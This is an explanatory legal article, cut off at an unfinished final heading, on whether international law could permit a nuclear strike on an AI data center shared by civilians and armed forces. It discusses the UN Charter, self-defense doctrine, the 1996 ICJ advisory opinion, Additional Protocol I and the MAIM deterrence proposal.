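# The Legality of Nuclear Strikes on AI Data Centers Used by Both Civilians and Armed Forces

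## What does the law ask about a nuclear strike on an AI data center?

An AI data center houses networked computers that train or run artificial intelligence models. Some of these facilities serve civilian customers and armed forces at the same time. No treaty deals specifically with a nuclear strike on such a facility, and no court has ruled on one. Whether a strike could be lawful therefore depends on two older, more general bodies of law. The law on the use of force, whose main text is the United Nations Charter, governs when a state may resort to force. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states fight. Lawyers disagree on several points about what these rules require.

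### Why the question arises

Data centers became regular targets of war in 2026. Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March, and Ukrainian drones struck facilities of the Russian internet company Yandex in October. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a survey by CEOBS, a British charity that tracks the environmental damage of wars, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17.

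Strategists discuss attacking or threatening data centers to stop a rival's AI project. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks). The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* lists conventional bombing and cyberattacks among the measures Stokes wants Washington to plan for, and quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

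A nuclear strike would go further than that. But the two countries that lead in AI both have nuclear weapons, and the largest AI campuses cover so much land that a few conventional missiles might not disable them.

### What an AI data center contains

The core of an AI data center is its halls of servers, many of which carry specialized chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. CNAS (2025) described amassing such chips as the current path to breakthrough AI. The chips are used for training, which builds a model by processing large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to do tasks such as answering a question or picking out vehicles in a satellite image.

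Most of the other equipment on the site keeps the servers running. A substation and transformers bring in electricity, and batteries and generators provide backup power. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which pumps, chillers and fans must remove or the machines shut down. Fiber-optic cables connect the halls to each other and to the outside world. The storage drives hold customers' data and the models themselves. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and its owner can keep a copy on another continent, so the model could survive a strike that destroyed the building.

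A typical data center has covered about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, while the original plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates was for ten square miles. Data centers cannot move and are hard to hide. CEOBS counts more than 12,000 of them in 179 countries and notes that many are in populated areas.

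Armed forces and civilians end up sharing data centers because cloud providers own the machines and rent computing on them to both. Software divides the servers among customers and can send each job wherever there is room, so a hospital's records system and an army's image-analysis program can run in the same hall, or on the same machine an hour apart.

Armies rent computing because they need more than they own. Modern operations produce large amounts of sensor data, and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says only commercial providers can now manage computing on that scale. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the closest legal analysis so far of strikes on such facilities, notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all won places on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. It also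 describes reports that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to operate an OpenAI language model. The computers that support a military operation can therefore be in a country that is not taking part in the war.

Civilian and military users share data centers only within limits. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data on American soil or on Defense Department premises, and a provider can reserve machines for one customer. But dependence on these data centers is growing. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls uninterrupted computing a national security priority because US government, defense and infrastructure systems are all adopting AI at the same time.

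### An invented example

Suppose State A is considering a nuclear strike on an AI campus in State B. The campus draws one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and about 500 people work there. State B's armed forces have contracted for 30% of the campus's computing, and the rest serves other customers, including hospitals and payment systems. A town of 40,000 people begins 3 km away.

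These figures do not describe a real site. The example leaves some facts open because the legal answer may depend on them: whether A and B are already at war, what the military does with its 30%, how powerful the warhead is, and whether it would explode in the air or at ground level. It also matters that the 30% is a share of the computing rather than of the building, because unless the operator keeps military work on separate machines, no part of the campus is distinctly military.

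### Two bodies of law, and why a strike must satisfy both

The law on the use of force governs whether State A may attack at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2017), names two exceptions, self-defense and UN authorization. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 42 lets the Security Council take military action. None of these articles mentions particular weapons, so they apply to nuclear weapons in the same way as to any others.

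Once State A is fighting, the law of armed conflict governs what it may attack, which weapons it may use, and how much care it must take to protect civilians. Lawyers often call this law *jus in bello* and the law on resorting to force *jus ad bellum*.

The law on when states may go to war is separate from the law on how they may fight, and teaching material from the ICRC calls the separation "absolute". The main consequence is that both sides in a war have the same duties and rights, whoever started it. The practical reason for this is that nearly every government at war says its cause is just. If a just cause loosened the rules on targeting, each side would claim the looser rules, and civilians on both sides would suffer.

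A lawful strike needs both a legal ground for using force and a lawful target. If State B invades State A, A may defend itself, but it still may not bomb one of B's towns. If A instead attacks B without any legal ground and hits only a remote missile battery, the attack is illegal, even though the choice of target may be lawful.

The leading authority on this point for nuclear weapons is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996, "the 1996 Opinion"). The judges disagreed sharply on other questions, but they held unanimously that a nuclear strike is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, and that it should also comply with the law of armed conflict.

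Proportionality has a different meaning in each body of law. In self-defense, it compares the defending state's use of force with the armed attack that state is responding to. In targeting, it compares the civilian harm an attacker expects from a particular attack with the military advantage the attacker hopes to gain. State A's strike could meet the first test and fail the second. The Court accepted that proportionality in self-defense may not by itself exclude nuclear weapons in every circumstance, but said that a proportionate use of force must also meet the law of armed conflict. *Can "jus ad bellum" override "jus in bello"?*, an article in the ICRC's law journal, finds that both scholars and international courts confuse the two meanings. It warns that this confusion is dangerous because it helps those who argue that a desperate enough defender may break the rules of war.

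### What the 1996 Opinion is

An advisory opinion is legal advice from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, to a body entitled to request it. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council request an opinion on "any legal question", and Article 65 of the Court's Statute lets the judges decide whether to give one.

In resolution 49/75 K of December 15, 1994, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The World Health Organization had also asked about nuclear weapons, but the Court rejected that request for lack of jurisdiction. Some states wanted the Court to refuse the Assembly too. They called the question vague and abstract, and feared that an answer would draw the Court into speculation or lawmaking, or upset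 disarmament talks. The Court voted 13 to 1 to answer and delivered its opinion on July 8, 1996.

The Opinion is not binding. The Court has said that it gives an advisory opinion to the organ that requested it, not to states, and that the purpose is to advise rather than to settle disputes between states. State A would not breach any duty merely by disagreeing with the Opinion. But the Charter and the customary rules that the Opinion interprets bind State A independently of the Opinion. (Customary rules are those that states generally follow and accept as law, whatever treaties they have joined.) If State A rejects the Court's interpretation, it therefore needs to offer a better one of the same law.

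The Opinion's generality limits its use here more than its advisory status does. The judges did not consider a particular target, warhead or town. They also reached no definite conclusion about whether a state may use nuclear weapons in self-defense when its survival is at stake. Applying the Opinion to a data center therefore requires argument that the Court has not supplied.

### Why the targeting rules cover the first strike

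The law of armed conflict governs a strike even if that strike opens the war. It applies once there is a "hostile resort to armed force" by one state against another, as Droege puts it in the *Fletcher Forum*. No declaration of war or return fire is needed, so State A cannot escape the targeting rules by striking first. Nor can it escape them by calling the operation something else, because whether the law applies depends on the facts.

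The Iranian drone attacks are a recent example. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel when it began bombarding the Emirates and Bahrain. Just Security concludes that the bombardment started an armed conflict between Iran and those two countries, so the targeting rules governed the strikes on the data centers there. Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles, whereas State A might use a single warhead, but a nuclear explosion on another state's territory is still a hostile resort to armed force under any interpretation.

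Three duties then apply. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the rules on choosing and attacking targets, sets them out for the states that have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, but they have the same basic duties under customary law.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Any other building is a civilian object and may not be attacked. The law has no third category for "dual-use" buildings. Distinction also limits the choice of weapon, because an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at a military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

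Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and to avoid, or at least reduce, civilian harm. They include looking for another weapon or method that would gain the same advantage with less harm to civilians. State A would have to take these steps, including establishing what the campus was used for, before launching.

The rule of proportionality in attack prohibits a strike, even on a military objective, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what the attacker expects when it decides to strike, and the rule sets no numerical ratio between them.

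### The order of the tests

For State A's strike, the law comes down to a series of questions:

1. Does State A have a right to use force against State B at all?
2. Does any treaty or customary rule forbid State A to use nuclear weapons, whatever the target?
3. Is the campus a military objective?
4. Can State A direct the explosion at the campus and limit its effects as the law requires?
5. Has State A taken all feasible precautions, including a search for less harmful means?
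6. Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the military advantage?
7. If the strike fails one of these tests, does any exception excuse it?

Lawyers could take some of these questions in a different order, but there is little point in weighing civilian deaths against the value of a target that State A is not allowed to attack. Failing any one question makes the strike unlawful unless an exception applies. The other questions still matter if the strike fails the first, because an aggressor still owes civilians every protection in the law of armed conflict, and a commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime whether or not the war itself was legal.

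## Could halting a rival's AI project count as self-defense?

In the invented example, State B has built an AI campus on its own land and has attacked nobody. Unless something else has happened between the two countries, State A would have to argue that the campus itself poses a danger that justifies the use of force. Most interpretations of the UN Charter rule that argument out. The more permissive ones require evidence that State B intends to attack, which the existence of a data center does not provide.

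### What the Charter requires

The ban on force in Article 2(4) also covers threats. It prohibits force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", as well as any other force that conflicts with the UN's purposes. State A could not avoid the ban by arguing that it only wants to destroy B's chips and not to take its land. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, a chapter of a Cambridge University Press book that restates the law as numbered rules, treats a nuclear attack as a violation of territorial integrity if it denies a government safe access to part of its own territory. The reference to the UN's purposes, the first of which is to maintain peace, covers almost every other case.

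State A therefore needs one of the two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force before anyone has attacked, because Article 39 of the Charter lets it act on a "threat to the peace". But the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each have a veto as permanent members, so self-defense is the only exception available in a dispute between them.

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, the right of self-defense depends on an armed attack. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, distinguished by their scale and effects. The United States takes a broader view, under which any unlawful use of force can trigger the right. State A has no right of self-defense under either view, because training an AI model is not a use of force. An armed attack has to cross a border. Economic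 or political pressure does not count as force even when it is severe, so A would have no right to bomb B's AI industry even if that industry impoverished A.

But a nuclear strike on the campus would almost certainly be an armed attack on B. B could then defend itself, and A could not claim self-defense against B's response. In *The Best Available Self-Defense*, a critique of both sides' legal claims in the Iran war, Khachatryan (2026) explains that an aggressor who fights off its victim's response is only continuing the original wrong.

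A state may also use force in self-defense only against its attacker, which matters when armed forces rent computing abroad. Khachatryan concludes that self-defense did not justify Iran's strikes on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai, since the Emirates had not attacked Iran, but he treats the American bases in the Gulf as American military objectives. If B's forces attacked A using servers in a third country, A would have to show that those servers were connected to the attack and could not treat the whole country as an enemy.

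### The conditions for nuclear self-defense

If B had attacked A, Article 51 would apply, and a nuclear response would have to meet the requirements that the International Court of Justice set out in paragraphs 37 to 44 of its 1996 Opinion. The Charter neither prohibits nor permits any particular weapon, but a weapon already outlawed by treaty or custom does not become lawful because it is used for a legitimate purpose. Customary law also requires every act of self-defense to be necessary and proportionate.

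Necessity means that measures short of force would probably not stop the attack. Proportionality limits the defender to the force needed to stop the attack, and is separate here from the targeting rule about civilian harm. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* notes the defender does not have to answer in kind, so A could respond to a cyberattack with missiles if nothing less would work. But a nuclear warhead would be very hard to justify if A could end the attack by cutting the campus's power supply.

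Some states argued before the Court that nuclear self-defense could never be proportionate because one nuclear strike would very probably lead to others. The Court did not rule on this argument. It declined to estimate the risk or to ask whether any nuclear weapons are precise enough to limit it. It said only that states must bear in mind the nature of all nuclear weapons and their "profound risks". State A would therefore face no blanket prohibition at this stage, but it would have to consider B's likely nuclear reply in its assessment.

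Article 51 also requires a state to report any action it takes in self-defense to the Security Council immediately, and the Court confirmed that this duty applies whatever weapon the state uses. The Council can still step in at any time. Reporting an unlawful strike does not make it lawful, but the duty to report means a government must put its reasons on record.

### How early a state may act

The words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 leave room for dispute about whether a state must wait until it is attacked, and the 1996 Opinion does not settle the question. The strictest reading allows force only once an attack has begun, which for a nuclear missile would mean after launch. Its advantage is that other states can observe a launch, whereas they can only infer intentions. Its critics reply that hypersonic missiles would leave the victim almost no time to respond. Under the strict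 reading, A may not use force against a model in training, or against a finished model that B has not used to attack it.

Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An AI project does not fit that formula, because training a large model takes weeks or months, and a government that can watch a data center campus grow has had time to deliberate and to try diplomacy, sanctions or limits on chip exports.

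A looser version allows the victim to use force at its last opportunity to defend itself. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* favors this test, which requires that the attacker be clearly committed to an armed attack and that the victim be about to lose any effective means of stopping it. In the chapter's example, a country has announced a nuclear attack on a neighbor and is moving its warheads from deep storage to a missile base. The neighbor may strike the warheads on the road, even without knowing the launch date, if it reasonably believes it will have no later chance to stop the attack.

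State A's best argument is that if B's next system could disable A's defenses within hours, A's last opportunity to act might come while the system was still in training. But the other half of the test requires evidence that B had decided to attack. The same chapter concludes that a state may not use force merely because a rival possesses nuclear weapons, has published a doctrine for using them, or makes aggressive statements without preparing to act on them. By the same reasoning, possessing an AI data center should not be enough to justify force.

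The result could change once B prepared to use the system. Suppose A learned that B was about to turn a finished model against the computers that control A's nuclear forces. The chapter treats disabling such a network as an armed attack even if nothing physically breaks, although it acknowledges that experts would probably disagree. On that view, A could act before the operation began. A would still have to show that destroying this campus was necessary to prevent the operation, and that doing so required a nuclear weapon.

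Preventive force goes further still, targeting a danger that might someday become an attack. It is the only theory that clearly covers an AI project with no hostile plan behind it. Khachatryan writes that the Charter has never accommodated it. The problem is that if A may bomb B's campus because B might one day use AI to dominate A, then B may bomb A's campuses and missile bases for the same reason, and each side would have a reason to go first.

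### Does the scale of the danger change the answer?

Some people who fear advanced AI think the size of the danger justifies acting sooner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt work toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. One article of their draft treaty rests on the claim that Article 51 of the UN Charter may allow pre-emptive action against the development of such a system.

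The size of a threatened harm affects how long a state must legally wait before using force in self-defense. A government facing annihilation can reasonably act with less certainty about timing than one facing a border raid. But there must still be an attack to defend against. Scher and colleagues worry most that developers could lose control of their own system, which would be an accident that endangered B along with everyone else. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* doubts that force in response to an unintended nuclear event could meet the necessity condition, since there is no attacker to repel. An AI system that kept doing damage might be a harder case, because force could at least be useful against it. Even so, Article 51 fits a state's decision to attack much better than it fits negligence.

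The UN Charter does little to stop a state from building something dangerous, which can be seen as a gap in the law. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the Charter and the law of armed conflict are badly inadequate for peacetime military preparations, especially those involving disruptive technologies. But such a gap does not entitle a rival to stop the state by force, because Article 2(4) prohibits force unless an exception applies, and the lack of a rule about AI is not an exception.

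### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Israel said it had acted in self-defense to keep Iraq from building a bomb. Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487*, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons) and that international inspectors had found its safeguards satisfactory. It also recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and considered Iraq entitled to redress. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

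The Council did not explain which part of Israel's argument had failed. Some members may have thought that there is no right of preventive self-defense, and others only that a reactor under inspection was not an imminent threat. Neither view helps State A much. A campus that serves hospitals and payment systems can be called peaceful at least as plausibly as a research reactor, although no inspectors can confirm that it is.

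The Council reacted less strongly to the attacks on Iran, and the legal claims made for them were more ambitious. Israel began striking Iran's nuclear and missile programs on June 13, 2025. Danon and Sa'ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, called the threat "existential and imminent" and the operation the last window of opportunity to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. This moves the window earlier, from the last chance to stop an attack, as in the standard test, to the last chance to stop a state from obtaining the means for one.

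Besides the nuclear program, Danon and Sa'ar cited the hundreds of ballistic missiles that Iran had fired at Israel in 2024, its support for armed groups around Israel's borders, its leaders' calls for Israel's destruction and its breach of nuclear safeguards. They described all this as an ongoing armed conflict. When American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, the US Mission to the UN (2025) called the strikes collective self-defense, meaning help for another state that has come under attack. It said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

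On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, carrying out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission to the UN described the new operation as the latest stage of the same conflict. Meletis (2026) reported in *The attack on Iran at the UN* that Israel also invoked Article 51.

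The State Department's legal adviser gave a fuller defense in April, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The adviser argued that the conflict had never ended, so the United States did not have to show that a new attack was coming or apply necessity and proportionality again. The adviser expressly did not rely on imminence. In a footnote, the adviser also argued that a state cannot be required to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that the last effective chance to act would come before the enemy obtains the weapon.

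Just Security calls the talk of an ongoing conflict a red herring, because the United States has not shown that Iran carried out an armed attack on either country. Writing about a later ceasefire in the same war, Khachatryan argues that a ceasefire ends the attack and that any further self-defense requires a new attack. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. In its statement, the United States uses a test for when the law of armed conflict stops applying to decide whether a state may resort to force, although it denies confusing the two bodies of law. If the American argument were right, State A could rely on any past exchange of fire that the parties had never properly ended, and would not have to show why it had to strike the campus now.

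The Security Council did not condemn the February attack. On March 11, with China and Russia abstaining, it adopted Resolution 2817, which demanded that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Khachatryan attributes this omission to the American veto, so it is poor evidence that states have accepted preventive self-defense. Just Security has discussed whether governments may turn to other justifications, such as calling a strike illegal but legitimate.

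### Why an AI project is different from a weapons program

Even if the arguments about Iran were sound, they would apply poorly to State B's campus. Israel and the United States cited past attacks and repeated threats as well as Iran's nuclear program, and neither claimed that the program alone was enough. Without a similar history between A and B, State A could point only to B's AI program.

Iran had also accepted limits on its nuclear activities, and inspectors could compare its uranium stocks with what a bomb requires. No comparable treaty restricts how large a model B may train. Scher and colleagues propose one that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. They concede, though, that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, so State A could hardly prove that its last opportunity to stop B was closing.

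Such a treaty would do more to improve A's evidence than to expand its right to use force. Breaking a treaty is a legal wrong, but Khachatryan notes that the injured parties may respond only with countermeasures that do not involve force. The treaty also could not bind a country that had refused to join it, and Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority over other agreements.

Developing an AI model reveals less about a government's plans than building a nuclear warhead, which has few uses besides destruction. The same training may improve a model's ability to schedule hospital staff and its ability to find weaknesses in a foreign power grid. In most cases, the state developing the model would have to make a further decision before the model harmed a rival, and under self-defense law it is normally that decision that could count as the attack.

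The last difference is that bombing a data center may not remove the threat. Bombing a reactor stops it from producing material for weapons, but after a strike on its data center, B could still run a copy of the model on machines elsewhere. The destroyed chips may take years to replace, so the strike might delay B's next system without removing the one that A fears, which makes it harder for A to call the strike necessary.

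### Threatening to strike

A state may hope to gain from threatening to bomb a data center even if it does not want to bomb one. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from the March 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state on the verge of a commanding lead in AI threatens its rivals' survival, whether it controls the resulting system or loses control of it. They therefore expect its rivals to threaten sabotage, which may deter all of them from racing for dominance.

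The proposed measures range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks that disable AI infrastructure. The proposal is modeled on nuclear deterrence, and its name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could destroy it in return. The comparison concerns how threats restrain each side, and the proposal does not call for using nuclear warheads on data centers.

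In paragraph 47 of the 1996 Opinion, the International Court of Justice held that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. Its two examples were threatening force to obtain territory and threatening force to make a state follow, or not follow, "certain political or economic paths". A demand that B shut down its campus or face a nuclear strike looks very much like the second example, because building an AI industry is an economic path and deciding how far to take it is a political choice.

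State A could reply that its concern is military and that deterrence is lawful. The Court recognized in the same paragraph that states signal a readiness to defend themselves in order to prevent unlawful attacks, and it did not declare nuclear deterrence illegal. In paragraph 48 it said that the legality of such a signal depends on the force the state has in mind, including whether a defensive use would necessarily violate necessity and proportionality. Ordinary deterrence threatens force in response to an attack. Under MAIM the trigger is a rival's progress in building AI, which may come long before any attack or without one. The threat is lawful only if striking at that point would be, so the same objections apply to it as to preventive force.

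The wording of the warning also matters. According to *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, acquiring a capability or keeping a general deterrent is not a threat, though some states consider merely possessing nuclear weapons to be one. An unlawful threat must be communicated, directly or indirectly, to a particular state, but it need not include a demand. Secretly planning a strike on B's campus would therefore not be a threat. The communication requirement is a problem for MAIM, whose designers want clear communication so that rivals do not start a war by mistake. The more plainly A tells B what it will bomb and when, the more clearly A has made a threat.

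Milder sabotage, such as quietly corrupting a training run, might not amount to a use of force if the damage was small. In that case, threatening to do it would not violate Article 2(4), though it could still be an unlawful intervention in B's affairs. A missile strike, conventional or nuclear, would clearly be a use of force.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of the proposal by restating its central prediction that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. This may well be right, since governments do make illegal threats. But Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend deterrence as a policy, and a policy must comply with the Charter. Calling a threat "imminent" is not enough to justify self-defense, which requires that an armed attack be imminent and that the victim's belief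 be reasonable. A rival's alarming lead in AI does not necessarily meet that test.

State A can lawfully warn B that it will use necessary and proportionate force against any armed attack, including one that B carries out with AI. That might deter B from using its AI system as a weapon, but it would not stop B from building the system.

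## Which treaties and customs bind states with nuclear weapons?

No nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice found no such ban in customary law either. So if State A had a right to use force against State B, choosing a nuclear weapon would not by itself break the law. But customary law still binds all nine nuclear-armed states to the ordinary rules on targeting. Some of them have also promised to limit where, or against whom, they will use nuclear weapons.

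### Why customary law covers nuclear weapons

A general practice becomes a customary rule only if states also believe that the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. In its 1996 Opinion, the International Court of Justice first looked for rules specific to nuclear weapons. It found none that authorizes their use, but it held that a weapon needs no such authorization to be lawful, because states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them. The Court therefore had to decide whether any rule prohibits nuclear weapons.

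Some states argued that the old bans on poison already cover nuclear weapons because of their radiation. The International Court of Justice disagreed in its 1996 advisory opinion. It found that states had understood those bans, in the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925, to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. States had outlawed biological and chemical weapons completely through dedicated treaties, in 1972 and 1993, but no such treaty existed for nuclear weapons in 1996.

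Opponents of nuclear weapons also cited the fact that nobody had used one in war since 1945 as evidence of a customary ban. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify using one had fortunately never arisen. The Court found states too deeply divided to infer a shared belief that the law forbade their use. It gave limited weight to the General Assembly's many resolutions calling nuclear weapons illegal, since many states had voted against several of them or abstained. The Court also noted that the earliest of these resolutions, from 1961, derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general rules of war, and reasoned that the Assembly could have cited a specific rule if one had existed.

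In paragraphs 74 to 87, the Court turned to those general rules, about which it had no doubts. It named distinction and a ban on causing unnecessary suffering to combatants as the two cardinal principles. The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, underlies both. It keeps people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. The Court called the fundamental rules "intransgressible" and held that they bind every state, whatever treaties it has ratified.

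Most of these rules are older than the atomic bomb, and a few lawyers had doubted that they could apply to it. The Court answered that humanitarian law covers all weapons, including future ones, and observed that no state had claimed to be free to use nuclear weapons without regard to it. Russia had told the judges that the restrictions "definitely also extend to nuclear weapons". The United Kingdom said it had always accepted that the general principles apply, and the United States said that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons just as it does conventional ones. These statements may be more useful against State A than the Court's own reasoning, because a government can reject an advisory opinion more easily than it can reject what its own lawyers told the judges.

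Custom also protects countries that stay out of the war. The Court held that the law of neutrality applies to every international armed conflict, whatever the weapon, though it did not specify what that law requires. Nauru had argued in the parallel World Health Organization case that a belligerent violates neutrality if a weapon used on enemy soil damages a neutral country. On that view, State A would be responsible for fallout that drifted from B's campus into a neutral country, even if A had not targeted that country.

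That the rules apply does not tell us which nuclear strikes they allow, if any. The Court acknowledged that this was the controversial part.

### The dispute over Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I contains the most detailed version of the targeting rules. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties: China, France, North Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and India and Israel did not sign.

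The three Western nuclear powers hold that the protocol does not regulate nuclear weapons. The United States recorded this understanding when it signed. The United Kingdom did so when it ratified in 1998, though its statement covers only the rules that the protocol introduced. France declared in 2001 that the protocol applies only to conventional weapons. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which host American nuclear bombs, made similar statements.

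These governments say the diplomats who wrote the protocol between 1974 and 1977 had agreed to leave nuclear weapons aside. American military lawyers have described this as an understanding among the negotiators. The Court found only that the conference had held no substantive debate on nuclear weapons and that nobody had proposed a specific solution.

The difference matters most for China, Russia and North Korea, which attached no nuclear statement when they joined. If the negotiators agreed on an exclusion, it covers every party. If the exclusion rests only on the statements of individual governments, the whole protocol also applies to those three states' nuclear weapons, at least in a war against another party. No court has decided between these readings.

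On either reading, the dispute concerns only the protocol's new rules. The Court held that the protocol did not replace the general customary rules, and that where it restated existing custom, that custom binds every state. So the definition of a military objective and the ban on attacking civilians would bind State A even if it had not ratified the protocol, or had ratified it with a statement.

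Some of the disputed rules could still affect a strike on an AI campus. Article 56 restricts attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, and on military objectives near them, if the attack might release dangerous forces and cause "severe" civilian losses. A campus that draws its gigawatt of power from an adjacent reactor could come under this rule. Articles 35 and 55 prohibit methods of warfare that an attacker expects to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, which a ground-level nuclear explosion might do. The United States holds that all three articles go beyond customary law. If that is right, they would bind State A only if it was a party to the treaty without a valid nuclear exclusion. Even if they did not bind it, State A would still have to count any deaths from a damaged reactor when weighing civilian harm.

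A government can also accept a rule as custom and then read it narrowly. In its review of the protocol, the US Joint Staff recommended that the United States, if it ever ratified, declare that civilian losses are excessive only when they are "tantamount to the total disregard" for civilians' safety. That threshold is much higher than the ordinary meaning of "excessive".

### What the nuclear-armed states accept today

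The United States has published far more about its legal position than Russia or China. According to the 2023 edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, neither treaty nor customary law contains a general ban on nuclear weapons. But the manual requires commanders to direct nuclear attacks at military objectives and prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

American policy documents contain similar commitments. The 2013 report on nuclear employment strategy required all plans to apply distinction and proportionality, and stated that the United States would not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic policy statement, added that any nuclear operations would follow the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for American service members. The 2022 review kept the commitment not to target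 civilians intentionally.

The best source on how American lawyers apply these principles is US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear operations and would carry them out. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) contains ten of the command's papers, with summaries. Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute, the research group that obtained the papers under the Freedom of Information Act. The papers date from 1995 to 2018 and are partly redacted, so they are better evidence of a long-held position than of current orders.

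That position is quite consistent. In October 1995 the command's chief lawyer wrote a memorandum for its senior staff that listed several "myths". One was that the law of armed conflict does not apply to nuclear operations, which the memorandum called "flatly wrong". Another was that the president, as commander in chief, can do whatever he wants. A 2005 guide for lawyers in the command's operations center starts from the premise that no international law makes nuclear weapons illegal in themselves, and then applies the same analysis as for any other weapon. A 2015 paper repeats the State Department's view that civilian objects keep their protection in nuclear war. (It also discusses strikes on purely economic targets, which it treats as normally civilian.)

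A checklist attached to a February 2000 memorandum shows how this was meant to work. The four steps are to determine whether the target is lawful, whether destroying it is necessary, which weapon is appropriate, and whether the attack would do disproportionate harm to civilians. The memorandum concluded that no special rule protected one category of target, which censors have redacted, so the commander had to decide whether the expected civilian harm clearly outweighed the military advantage. No treaty gives data centers special protection, so the lawyers would presumably have treated them the same way.

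The United Kingdom and France accept the customary rules but hold that the protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. Russia has not repudiated its 1995 statement to the Court, but its more recent public documents mainly describe when it might use nuclear weapons. The doctrine it issued in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also allows one to enemy action against important state or military infrastructure, if the loss would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. A cyberattack run from an AI data center might fit that description. However, a doctrine of this kind announces what a government might do without showing that it would be legal.

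China's legal position is harder to establish because China took no part in the 1996 proceedings, in which France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all argued. China joined Additional Protocol I without making a statement about nuclear weapons. It has also long promised never to be the first to use them, a promise the United States has not made. If State A were China, opening a war with a nuclear strike on B's campus would break China's promise, whatever the campus was used for.

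Of the remaining four, India and North Korea filed written statements with the Court, and Israel and Pakistan did not take part. The customary rules bind all four states whether or not they took part.

### Legal review and the duty to refuse

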